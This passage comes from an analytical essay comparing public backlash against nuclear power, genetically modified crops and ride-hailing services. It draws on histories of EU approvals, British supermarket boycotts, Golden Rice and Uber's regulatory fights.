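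Outcomes followed the veto points more closely than the size of the protests. Four countries are too few to prove much, and France also had more to lose by stopping because it had less coal than Germany. Poland offers a comparison within one country. Its Communist government began building a plant at Żarnowiec on the Baltic coast in the early 1980s. *The Political Afterlife of a Nuclear Catastrophe*, in London Ukrainian Review, describes how Chernobyl brought together anarchists, Catholic groups, scientists and mothers with prams as the regime weakened, and how nearly a million people took part in a regional referendum in 1990. The new democratic government abandoned the plant, though the government was also nearly broke.

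After Fukushima, Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors for inspection without holding a referendum. By custom, a utility needs the local governor's consent to restart a reactor, and by February 2024, 12 were running again. A United Nations committee found no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation. The evacuation did much more harm, and the Japanese government counted 2,313 deaths among evacuees. One study cited by Poberejsky and Gex attributes about 4,500 more deaths between 2011 and 2014 to cold, because the shutdown raised electricity prices and people heated their homes less.

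### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Reactor building never stopped worldwide, but it shifted away from the West. China approved about ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, and Chinese construction costs fell in the 2000s and then held steady. *The Nuclear Energy Race* counts about 70 reactors under construction worldwide, few of them in the West. Because a reactor in Guangdong does not supply electricity to Ohio, this shift did little to replace the power that unbuilt Western reactors would have generated.

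Politics in the United States have shifted in favor of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up licensing, with large majorities in both parties. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, the clearest attempt so far to reverse the tightening of regulation, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, where approval had been taking six or seven years, and to rewrite its rules in the same period. It also directed the Commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, which is the basis for much of its rulebook.

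Nuclear power has also gained new buyers. Electricity demand is growing again, and technology companies are signing large contracts for nuclear energy to run their data centers, as Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy notes. For decades the benefits of a new reactor were spread thinly over millions of customers who would never lobby for it, but now a few very rich companies have a strong interest in getting one built. One of the first big deals involved Three Mile Island. The undamaged reactor there closed in 2019, at a time of cheap natural gas and weak growth in demand. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* lists both among the reasons for the decline of the American fleet. In 2024 the reactor's owner agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft.

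Faster licensing may not help as much as its supporters hope. The only large reactors both started and finished in the United States this century are two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They received their license in 2012 and met little organized resistance, but they still ran years late and cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Some of the delay and extra cost resulted from the long halt in construction, which left the country without experienced builders. Backlash can therefore slow a technology even after opposition has faded, because a president cannot restore lost skills by order.

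The reform could also provoke the next backlash. A few weeks after the orders, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Commission and its former chair, without giving a cause. Lovering, in *When Power Becomes a Liability*, worries that a regulator seen as obedient will lose the public trust the industry spent decades rebuilding. Hinderstein (2026), writing for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, also treats public confidence as necessary for siting and building new plants. Slovic's account suggests that if people come to believe the regulator approves whatever the White House wants, they will see even a minor accident at a new reactor as a sign of many more to come.

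## Genetically modified crops, from the 1990s to the present

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered in a laboratory, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. They never caused an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and official reviews repeatedly found the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones. Opponents still drove GM crops out of most European supermarket food within three years of the first large shipments, working through shops at least as much as through governments.

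### The first shipments, 1996

European activists began questioning genetic engineering in the 1980s, some of them using tactics learned in the anti-nuclear movement. Organized opposition therefore existed before GM food went on sale, but few people listened. In the mid-1990s, Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a GM tomato purée in Britain. It had a conspicuous label and cost about 18 percent less by weight than ordinary purée, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*, and shoppers received it fairly well.

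On March 20, 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. On April 3, the European Union approved the import and processing of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to tolerate its weedkiller, Roundup. The soybean had no connection to mad cow disease, but officials were again vouching for something unfamiliar in food. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005) attributes much of Europe's hostility to genetically modified food to this loss of trust in officials. In a 2002 survey, 14 percent of Europeans trusted national governments to tell the truth about biotechnology, while 46 percent trusted environmental organizations.

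American grain handlers mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones. Soya was in about 60 percent of processed foods, according to The Independent, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the GM beans. In October 1996, 300 organizations from 48 countries announced a boycott of GM soy and maize, according to Green Left's *Opposition grows to genetically engineered soybeans* (1996). That autumn the first ship carrying the beans sailed for Hamburg, where it faced protests. At the end of November, Greenpeace activists climbed cranes at Liverpool docks to stop the first direct shipment to Britain, and police arrested them.

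The protests against GM crops were small. *Go Mobilize*, a history of the campaign by someone who has taken part in protests against AI, found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The antinuclear movement had achieved less with far larger crowds.

### Supermarkets drop GM ingredients, 1998 and 1999

In February 1998 the Soil Association, which represents organic farmers, urged British supermarkets to stop selling GM food by 2000. Iceland, a frozen-food retailer, was the first chain to act. On March 20, FWi's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) reported that the company would remove GM ingredients from all its own-label products from May. Much of the industry thought this impossible, but Iceland had found suppliers, mostly American, who would keep non-GM soya separate. Its chairman, Malcolm Walker, was a member of Greenpeace. Iceland's pre-tax profits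 rose from £50 million in 1998 to £65 million soon after, according to The Irish Times' *Britain's green grocer started out on a Welsh roadside*, though the pledge may not have been the reason.

In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai claimed on British television that experimental GM potatoes, which were not on sale, had damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for publicizing results that no other scientist had reviewed. On February 12, 1999, the Guardian printed a letter from about twenty scientists supporting him, and GM food led the national news for more than a week. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded that the work was too flawed to show harm.

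*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), written for the British parliament's science office, analyzed the coverage. In January 1999, before the story took off, a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food also mentioned mad cow disease, compared with 13 percent over the full five months of the study. Political reporters wrote more of the news stories than any other group, and science and technology specialists never wrote more than 15 percent. By then the argument was mostly about whether to believe ministers, and Pusztai's rat experiments were only a small part of it.

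That spring, Marks & Spencer announced that it would remove GM foods, and Sainsbury's followed within weeks. On April 28, FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999) reported that Tesco, the biggest British retailer, and Unilever, the world's largest food processor, were doing the same. Every major British supermarket chain now had a policy against GM ingredients. Tesco acted after a survey in which only one customer in four wanted them removed.

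Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, measured opposition to GM food in 1996 and 1999. Mohorčich (2018) collects the results in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*.

| Country | Opposed in 1996 (%) | Opposed in 1999 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | +30 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | +26 |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 | +25 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | +20 |
| France | 46 | 65 | +19 |
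| Italy | 39 | 51 | +12 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | +8 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | +3 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | +1 |

The British figure for 1999 is a little uncertain, since Mohorčich also gives it as 51 percent. The timing of the second survey is a bigger problem, because interviewers carried it out late in the year, after the supermarkets and several governments had already acted. Some of the rise in opposition may therefore have been a reaction to actions such as Tesco's removal of GM products from its shelves.

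### The halt on approvals, 1998 to 2004

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied through one member state, and the others could object or ask for more evidence. Even after approval, a government could ban the crop at home under a safeguard clause if it had new evidence of risk. Austria used the clause in February 1997 against an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved the month before. This was the first binding European restriction, and it came less than a year after the soybean's approval. Luxembourg followed, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, chose not to take either country to court.

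Campaigners also targeted the approval process. According to Mohorčich, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave scientific papers to sympathetic officials in Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg and introduced them to critical scientists. Those officials asked for more data on each application, often justifiably because the companies had submitted scant documentation, and approvals stalled during 1998. Green parties were also gaining seats in parliaments and cabinets. In July 1998 the French prime minister announced a two-year moratorium on GM varieties, such as oilseed rape, that might cross with other species.

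A Reuters chronology, reproduced in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), dates the EU's last approvals of GM foods to April 1998 and its last approvals of any GM plants, two carnations, to October 1998. No law imposed the halt. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would refuse new approvals until the EU had rules on labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005) gives the date as June 24. Accounts that date the halt to 1999 count from this declaration, but the EU had already approved nothing for eight months. A few refined products, such as oil from GM rapeseed, still entered the EU through a simpler notification procedure.

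The newspaper controversy over the Pusztai affair began four months after the last approval, so the affair cannot explain how the halt began, though it is often treated as the cause of all these events. It can help to explain why the big supermarkets acted when they did, and perhaps the ministers' declaration.

The halt ended once the EU had made its rules stricter. From April 2004 any food made from a GM crop had to carry a label, even a refined oil with no detectable trace of modified DNA, and firms had to keep records of where each GM product came from and where it went. Accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent were exempt. On May 19 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn from the Swiss company Syngenta for eating but not for planting, the first new approval since 1998. The Commission hoped that labels would win back consumers, but manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid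 the label, and more than a year later hardly any labeled food was on sale.

### Why a few retailers could close a market

A regulator that wants to ban a food usually has to show some evidence of harm, and the company can appeal. A supermarket can stop buying the food without proof of harm or a law, and Monsanto had no right to shelf space at Tesco.

A small minority of customers can be enough to make a supermarket chain drop GM ingredients. Suppose a chain sells £1 billion of own-label food a year at a 5 percent profit margin, and GM ingredients would save it £200,000. If one customer in a hundred would shop elsewhere because of them, the chain would lose £10 million in sales and £500,000 in profit, so it would drop the ingredients. Marks & Spencer told a parliamentary inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. When members asked how many, it said a rather small percentage, but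 that even fewer positively wanted GM food. Once one chain drops GM ingredients, others risk losing more sales by keeping them, because their unhappy customers can shop there instead.

Swiss voters rejected a ban in a 1998 referendum, with 66 percent against, but in 2005 they accepted a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. A referendum counts people who don't much care equally with people who do, whereas a retailer worried about losing trade listens mainly to customers who might leave.

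Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason for the campaign's success. Two decades of mergers had left Europe with a few powerful supermarket chains, which competed fiercely, often on food quality. The supermarkets could get ordinary soya elsewhere, but seed companies could reach European shoppers only through the supermarkets. In the United States, processors and grain handlers were more concentrated and retailers less so. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, compare the British campaign with a similar American one and find that the latter had a negligible effect. Industry structure explains how British shoppers' worries affected farmers in Iowa, but it was not the only difference between the two countries. Americans also trusted their food regulator more and had no mad cow crisis at the time.

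Monsanto's head, Robert Shapiro, told a hostile Greenpeace audience, "If I'm a bully, then I'm not a very successful bully." In February 2000 the British supermarket chain Iceland announced that by the end of September all its meat and other animal products would come from livestock raised on non-GM feed. It aimed the warning at American farmers, who were about to choose their spring seed. Those farmers had already lost the European market for bulk maize because their shipments mixed in varieties that the EU had not approved. Before 1997 Europe took about 4 percent of American maize exports, worth some $300 million a year. By 2004 its share was below 0.1 percent.

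Consumer pressure on supermarkets worked only where shoppers could see the GM ingredient on a label. EU law has never required a label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, and European farmers kept importing large quantities of GM soya and maize by-products. British supermarkets' promises to avoid GM feed lasted about a decade. Asda dropped its promise for poultry and eggs in 2010, Morrisons did so in 2012, and by 2013 every large British chain except Waitrose had done the same. An article in The Conversation found no noticeable reaction from customers. The backlash displaced GM farming on a large scale, since Europe kept the crops out of its own fields but fed its pigs on GM soya from the Americas.

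### Tobacco, potatoes and wheat

Buyers had stopped a GM crop before the European campaign began. In 1992 China started growing the world's first commercial GM crop, a virus-resistant tobacco, and withdrew it between 1995 and 1997. Mohorčich attributes the withdrawal to tobacco buyers, especially American cigarette makers, who feared that smokers would reject GM tobacco.

In North America, where regulators readily approved GM crops, the clearest case of backlash is the potato. In the mid-1990s Monsanto introduced the NewLeaf potato, which makes a protein that kills the Colorado potato beetle. By the end of the decade farmers were planting about 50,000 acres of it, but fast-food chains had begun to worry about campaigns against their french fries. In 2000 McDonald's told its suppliers to stop using GM potatoes, the big processors told growers the same, and Monsanto withdrew the NewLeaf in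 2001. No agency had found anything wrong with it. Farmers lost little by giving it up, because a new insecticide introduced at about the same time controlled the same beetle, so few of them fought to keep it.

Many farmers themselves opposed GM wheat. Monsanto had developed a wheat that tolerated Roundup, much like the soybean that American growers had eagerly adopted. But the United States exported about half of its wheat and Canada exported most of its crop, and millers in Japan and Europe said they would not accept GM grain. Because grain elevators mix wheat from many farms, a few GM fields could have cost everyone those sales. Monsanto shelved the project in May 2004, before any country had approved the wheat for planting. The seed had also become less attractive commercially because farmers were planting less spring wheat. To avoid the same problem with exports, Argentina approved a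 drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its main buyer, agreed to import it, which Brazil did the next year.

### The crops that spread anyway

| Year | Million hectares | Year | Million hectares | Year | Million hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.7 | 2003 | 67.7 | 2010 | 148.0 |
| 1997 | 11.0 | 2004 | 81.0 | 2011 | 160.0 |
| 1998 | 27.8 | 2005 | 90.0 | 2012 | 170.3 |
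| 1999 | 39.9 | 2006 | 102.0 | 2013 | 175.2 |
| 2000 | 44.2 | 2007 | 114.3 | 2014 | 181.5 |
| 2001 | 52.6 | 2008 | 125.0 | 2015 | 179.7 |
| 2002 | 58.7 | 2009 | 134.0 | 2016 | 185.1 |

These worldwide totals, from an industry-supported body that Mohorčich cites, show no sign of decline. By 2023 the area planted had passed 200 million hectares. In 2016 the United States had 39 percent of the total, about 72 million hectares, followed by Brazil with 27 percent (50 million), Argentina with 13 percent (24 million), and Canada and India with 6 percent (11 million) each. Spain, the main European grower, planted roughly 0.1 million.

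Early growth in the area planted with GM crops slowed visibly only in 2000, when the area rose by 4.3 million hectares after gaining 12.1 million the year before. American farmers cut back on GM maize that year, in the first planting season after the European supermarkets acted. The boycott may have contributed, but farmers also had less reason to pay extra for the seed because the corn borer, the pest that most of this maize resists, had done little damage in 1999.

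Four crops make up nearly all of the area planted with GM crops. Soybeans account for half, maize for a third, cotton for 12 percent and canola for 5 percent. People mostly encounter them as animal feed, cloth, oil or syrup. Farmers gained simpler weed control and less insect damage, and became a constituency with a strong interest in keeping the seeds. Shoppers got slightly cheaper ingredients at best, so they had little reason to defend the crops. GM microbes produce most of the world's insulin, but the European campaign never threatened it, because diabetics could see exactly what they would lose.

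Backlash therefore redirected the technology more than it slowed it. Companies invested in feed and fiber crops and mostly abandoned GM wheat, potatoes and other foods that people eat directly. According to Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, some of the largest firms also cut their investment in agriculture or sold their farm divisions in the late 1990s. It is harder to say how much Europe itself gave up. It grows little cotton and not much soya, and the corn borer is a serious pest only in some regions, so European farmers would never have planted GM crops on an American scale even if every government had welcomed them.

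### Zambia and the trade ruling

In 2002 drought left several countries in southern Africa short of food, and the United States offered maize from its ordinary supply, much of it GM. Some of Zambia's neighbors accepted the maize once it was milled, which prevented farmers from planting it. Zambia refused it in any form, though nearly three million of its people needed help, and President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison. His government doubted that tests based on Americans' diets applied to people who eat maize at almost every meal. It also feared losing farm exports to Europe if GM plants spread in Zambia's fields.

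In May 2003, President Bush accused Europe of worsening famine in Africa, which EU officials angrily denied. Europe had not told Zambia to refuse genetically modified food aid, but poor exporting countries had good reason to watch what European supermarkets would buy. Governments with few experts of their own also saw European fears as evidence that the crops were unsafe. The World Food Programme found other grain, and the mass starvation that many had predicted did not follow.

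That same month the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require a scientific basis for food safety barriers. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU, finding that a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 had caused "undue delay" in approvals and that bans in six countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The Green group in the European Parliament pointed out with some satisfaction in *No GMOs in our fields or on our tables* that the ruling left the EU's labeling law standing. The ruling changed very little, because the EU had already restarted approvals and trade law could not make supermarkets stock GM food.

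### Golden Rice

The strongest accusation against the opponents concerns Golden Rice, a crop meant for people who cannot afford a varied diet. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues described a rice with added genes for making beta-carotene, which colors the grain yellow and which the body turns into vitamin A. Greenpeace campaigned against Golden Rice, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial planting. A Philippine appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024, ruling that the rice's safety was not sufficiently established.

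The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade. They also calculated that waiting made sense only if a government believed the crop's drawbacks amounted to at least $199 million a year, a figure they read as a measure of the opposition's power.

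Both figures depend on the rice having been ready in the early 2000s, but it wasn't. The first version contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, too little to do much good. A 2005 version contained up to 37 micrograms per gram, but the leading line had disappointing yields in Philippine field tests, and breeders had to switch to another. The International Rice Research Institute, which led the work, began applying for approvals only around 2016, after the period the estimate covers. The $199 million is also a weak measure of the opposition's power. It is the amount that would justify the delay if the delay were a choice, so delays caused by failed field trials make the opposition look more powerful.

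Supplements and fortified food helped reduce vitamin A deficiency among young children in the Philippines from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008. Critics conclude that Golden Rice was never as urgent as its supporters said.

Potrykus reasonably replies that the rules themselves slowed the breeding. Each genetic insertion needed its own expensive safety file, so the team had to commit to one line early, and it had trouble getting permission for outdoor trials that would have exposed a bad choice sooner. The backlash therefore caused some of the delay before 2016. Its role after 2021 is much clearer, because the Philippines had an approved crop and opponents used a court to stop it. Nobody has a good estimate of the total harm, and the figure of 1.4 million years of life lost is probably much too high for the decade it describes.

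### The opt-out of 2015 and the law of 2026

After 2004, the EU's national ministers could rarely gather the large majority needed to accept or reject a genetically modified crop, so the decision fell to the Commission, which usually approved imports. The ministers first reached such a majority in June 2005, when they voted to protect five countries' bans on crops the EU had approved. The EU approved only one new crop for planting, a starch potato called Amflora, in 2010. It soon left the market, and a court annulled the approval in 2013.

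In March 2015 a new EU directive let each member government ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, without showing any risk. By that October, 17 countries had opted out for their whole territory, and Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia had opted out too. Supporters of GM crops had hoped that reluctant countries would then stop blocking the willing ones, but ten years later farmers in the EU were still growing only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998.

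Meanwhile, plant breeders had taken up gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the EU's 2001 GMO law. The law thus held back a technique that was different from, and arguably milder than, the one it was written for.

The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026, as Regulation 2026/1388. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and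 approval under the GMO rules. Parliament insisted that category 1 exclude plants made to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide, the two traits that started the original dispute. Plants with genes from unrelated species, and all edited animals and microbes, also stay under the old rules.

According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but applies only from July 17, 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, gene-edited plants remain GMOs in law. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedures.

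It also makes edited crops much harder to block through supermarkets. Bags of category 1 seed will carry a label, but food made from the plants need not, and the edits can be impossible to tell from natural mutations. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect consumers, farmers and breeders. The opponents did keep edited plants out of organic farming, so shoppers who want to avoid them can still look for the organic label.

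## Ride-hailing and robotaxis since 2010

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft let people order a car through a phone app, and they take a share of each fare. Opposition to them formed within months, much faster than opposition to nuclear power. The companies mostly kept growing anyway, partly because their customers would fight for them. People used to getting a cheap ride in five minutes notice immediately if a city takes it away, whereas European shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya and did not miss it.

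### Launching without permission

Uber, then called UberCab, started carrying passengers in San Francisco in June 2010. In October, the city's transit agency and the California Public Utilities Commission ordered it to stop running what they considered an unlicensed taxi company. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. It already had defenders, including mikerowan, whose petition *Let UberCab be Uber* urged people in the technology business not to let officials bully the company.

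Uber's first drivers were licensed chauffeurs, so it could argue that it was operating legally. Its rivals Lyft and Sidecar broke the rules more clearly in 2012, when they began sending out ordinary people in their own cars. The Commission fined all three companies $20,000 each that November, but this did not deter them, and Uber soon offered the same kind of service. In June 2013 the Los Angeles taxi administrator ordered them to stop, even though the state had by then authorized them, according to Auto Rental News' *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order* (2013). In September 2013, less than three years after banning the business, the Commission created a new legal category for such companies, which required insurance and background checks but set no limit on the number of cars.

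Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe a similar pattern across American cities and states. A newcomer successfully ignores the old rules instead of waiting for lawmakers to repeal them. Lawmakers then write separate rules for the newcomer and leave taxis under the old ones. The newcomer mostly gets the rules it wants, a result Collier, Dubal and Carter call "challenger capture".

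By late 2017 Uber operated in more than 700 cities in 84 countries, including 257 cities in the United States (Thelen 2018, *Regulating Uber*). Taxi owners had good reason to fight it. The price of a New York medallion, the permit a yellow cab needs, fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 in 2016.

### Turning riders on officials

Uber used investors' money to keep fares low when it entered a city. Low fares attracted riders, riders attracted drivers, and more drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted more riders. By the time officials had decided what to do, thousands of voters were using the service every week.

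By Olson's logic, those riders should have been poor allies, since hardly any of them would spend an hour writing to the city council. Uber reduced that to a few seconds by putting a protest button in its app. In July 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of app-based car services in New York, Uber added a "De Blasio" option that showed riders 25-minute waits and let them send a complaint to the city. According to WRAL, the mayor did not have the votes on the council and withdrew the plan days before the council was due to decide.

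The company also decided which opinions riders could express through the button. Some may have wanted Uber to stay and its drivers to earn more, but the button did not include that option.

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this advantage "platform power". An ordinary large company influences politicians by lobbying them or threatening to invest elsewhere. A company with platform power can also rely on politicians' fear of annoying its daily users. This works best where those users vote. Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travelers, faced stricter rules than Uber in many cities because its guests lived somewhere else, while the neighbors who complained about them were local voters.

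The argument rests on a few chosen cases, and Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platform power is too recent to test systematically. Uber was also hiring lobbyists across the United States and competing with taxi companies that many riders disliked, so some politicians would probably have sided with it even without messages from riders. Users who are attached to a product can also oppose the company that makes it, as in 2025, when people protested OpenAI's withdrawal of an AI model.

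In a lecture reported by STIAS (2019), a South African research institute, Thelen said that governments that want to regulate Uber should act before it has a large and loyal following, because afterwards "no politician wants to be the one to take away consumer accessibility".

### Why New York's cap passed in 2018

On August 8, 2018, the New York City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop licensing new app-based cars for a year. Reuters' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018) called it the first such cap in a major American city. The number of these cars had risen from 12,600 in 2015 to more than 80,000, according to Courthouse News Service. Fortune (2018) reported that they made 17 million trips a month in a city with just under 14,000 yellow cabs.

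Riders liked the service as much as ever, but the growth had created new opponents. The extra cars slowed traffic, even for people who never used the app, and put Uber's own drivers at odds with the company. Existing drivers lose money when more cars join, so a freeze on new cars protects them. Driver incomes had fallen, and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance linked six suicides among the city's professional drivers to their financial troubles. In 2015 Uber could present itself as the defender of both riders and drivers, but by 2018 many drivers were cheering the mayor at a rally.

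Axios (2018) noted that the freeze applied to cars, so new drivers could still get licenses. Wheelchair-accessible cars were exempt. According to the New York City government's summary of the bills, the taxi commission also gained the power to limit the number of cars after the year ended and was required to set minimum pay for drivers. The New York City Mayor's Office (2018) expected the pay rule to raise drivers' take-home pay by about 20 percent, or more than $6,000 a year, which implies that they had been taking home about $30,000.

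The city extended the freeze in 2019, and in 2024 the apps provided only about 20 million trips a month. The pandemic and new surcharges on rides caused some of that slow growth, but this is still the clearest case of backlash limiting ride-hailing in a large American city. The freeze came when the fleet was already more than six times as large as when the first attempt failed.

### Germany, Sweden and the United States

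Taxi drivers protested against Uber in many countries, with mixed results. On June 11, 2014, they blocked streets in London, Paris, Berlin, Madrid and other European cities. Uber said that its new sign-ups in Britain that day were 850 percent higher than a week earlier, so the protest may mainly have advertised the company. In France, where parliament had already outlawed paid rides with unlicensed drivers, taxi drivers blocked roads and airports in June 2015 and overturned cars. Eight days later Uber suspended UberPop, its cheap European service with unlicensed drivers, but kept operating in France with licensed ones.

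Thelen argues that Uber fared differently in Germany, Sweden and the United States because it raised a different issue in each country and so faced a different set of opponents. The strictness of existing rules cannot explain the difference, because Germany and the United States both regulated taxis heavily and Uber prospered only in the United States. Nor can good public transportation, since Sweden, like Germany, had it but let Uber stay.

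In the United States, the fight over ride-hailing took place city by city. Uber could point to the cities that had let it in, present the taxi companies as a monopoly, and appeal to the state legislature if a city council refused. Most state bills on ride-hailing won more than 70 percent of the votes in both parties.

German taxi companies had national associations and fought Uber in court. Uber launched UberPop in Berlin in April 2014, and by September a court had issued a nationwide injunction against it. A fuller ruling in Frankfurt in March 2015 effectively banned the service across the country. Few drivers signed up because they faced enormous fines, and even in Munich riders waited a long time for a car. Uber therefore never gained the many satisfied users who protected it in New York. It could not have used their support in the same way, because German judges were deciding whether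 it had broken competition law and did not depend on riders' votes.

Sweden had removed its limits on taxi numbers in 1990, so Uber could enter as just another taxi brand. The problem was tax, because Uber paid drivers through the Netherlands, where the Swedish authorities could not see the payments. The cars had to carry taximeters, but drivers typically set them to a fixed fare of 90 kronor however long the trip was. Taxi companies, unions and the tax agency all objected, and Uber closed UberPop in Sweden in May 2016. Its service with licensed drivers continued, and a government commission proposed replacing the taximeter with equipment that could report app fares.

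To support this account, Thelen coded 631 newspaper articles about disputes over Uber. The taxi industry appears in 58 percent of the German articles and 23 percent of the American ones. Tax authorities are among the five most-mentioned groups only in Sweden. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, and German law was also clearer about unlicensed drivers than many American city codes. But the account also fits Denmark, where the largest union, 3F, paid for comic videos about a driver named Poul Uberman whose work undermines the welfare state. Culpepper and Thelen count 2.4 million views of the videos, in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in April 2017, two months after political parties there agreed on a strict new taxi law.

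In December 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled, in a case brought by Barcelona taxi drivers, that Uber was a transportation service and not merely an app. Each country could therefore apply its own taxi rules to Uber. The ruling removed Uber's best legal argument in Europe but had little practical effect, since UberPop had already closed in most of western Europe.

Refusing a license can have little effect on a company that is already large, as happened with Uber in London. In September 2017 the city's transport authority declined to renew Uber's license, citing its handling of serious crimes and of driver checks. Uber had about 40,000 drivers and 3.5 million riders there, and its petition gathered 500,000 signatures within hours. It won a short license in 2018 after promising changes, lost it again in 2019, and got it back from a court in 2020. British law let Uber keep operating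 while it appealed, so its service continued throughout.

### AB5 and Proposition 22

Drivers found it much harder to organize than riders did. Uber treats them as independent contractors, so American law gives them no minimum wage, overtime or right to form a union. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017) found that most driver protests attracted fewer than 30 people. When drivers went on strike by turning off their apps, the shortage of cars could push up fares and draw other drivers onto the road. This was one of the problems with a boycott that San Francisco drivers called for the 2016 Super Bowl, and few drivers joined it.

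Drivers brought dozens of class actions claiming that they were employees, but none had reached trial by 2017. Uber preferred to settle, sometimes for more than the driver could have won. Six states passed laws classifying drivers as contractors. Uber left Alaska after the state fined it $71,000 for misclassifying drivers. It returned two years later, when the legislature exempted it from the workers' compensation rules. Collier and colleagues concluded that if regulators could not protect workers at Uber, which controls its drivers unusually closely, they were unlikely to protect them on other platforms.

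That soon looked too pessimistic. New York set its pay floor in December 2018, and Seattle followed later. *The Growing Role of Localities in the United States* (Gerstein and Gong, 2022) describes the two cities as leaders in regulating this kind of work. California went further with Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which took effect in January 2020. Under AB5, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. Uber would have struggled with the second condition in particular, because it would have had to argue that driving passengers is not its usual business.

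In August 2020 a California judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both said they would have to shut down in the state, and an appeals court suspended the order hours before they were due to do so. The companies had meanwhile put Proposition 22 on the November ballot, a measure to keep app-based drivers as contractors and give them some benefits. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, or roughly $20 for each yes vote, which was then a record for a California ballot measure. Their opponents spent about $20 million. The companies also messaged riders and drivers through their apps. The measure passed with about 59 percent of the vote.

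The companies' spending surely helped the measure pass, but it may not have decided the result. Riders had been told to expect higher fares and longer waits if the measure failed, and many drivers wanted to remain contractors.

Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a request and dropping off the passenger. In 2021, when California's minimum wage was $14 for large employers, that came to $16.80 an hour. A driver who spent a third of each hour waiting for requests was guaranteed $11.20 an hour, plus 30 cents for each mile driven on a job, and had to pay for the car out of that. A state judge struck down the measure in August 2021, an appeals court largely restored it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. AB5 therefore never forced Uber to employ its California drivers, although it probably pushed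 the company into offering the pay guarantee. In 2025 the state gave drivers the right to unionize while remaining contractors.

In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers", a category between contractor and employee. Uber then began paying its 70,000 British drivers at least the minimum wage for time spent on jobs, plus holiday pay.

Uber kept growing despite this opposition. Its annual trips, including food deliveries, rose from 5.2 billion in 2018 to 11.3 billion in 2024, with one sharp fall during the pandemic. But opponents permanently removed unlicensed drivers from most of western Europe, which made rides there scarcer and more expensive than they would otherwise have been. Complete exclusion rarely lasted. Uber later expanded again in Germany through licensed car-hire firms, and it returned to Denmark in 2025 with licensed taxis.

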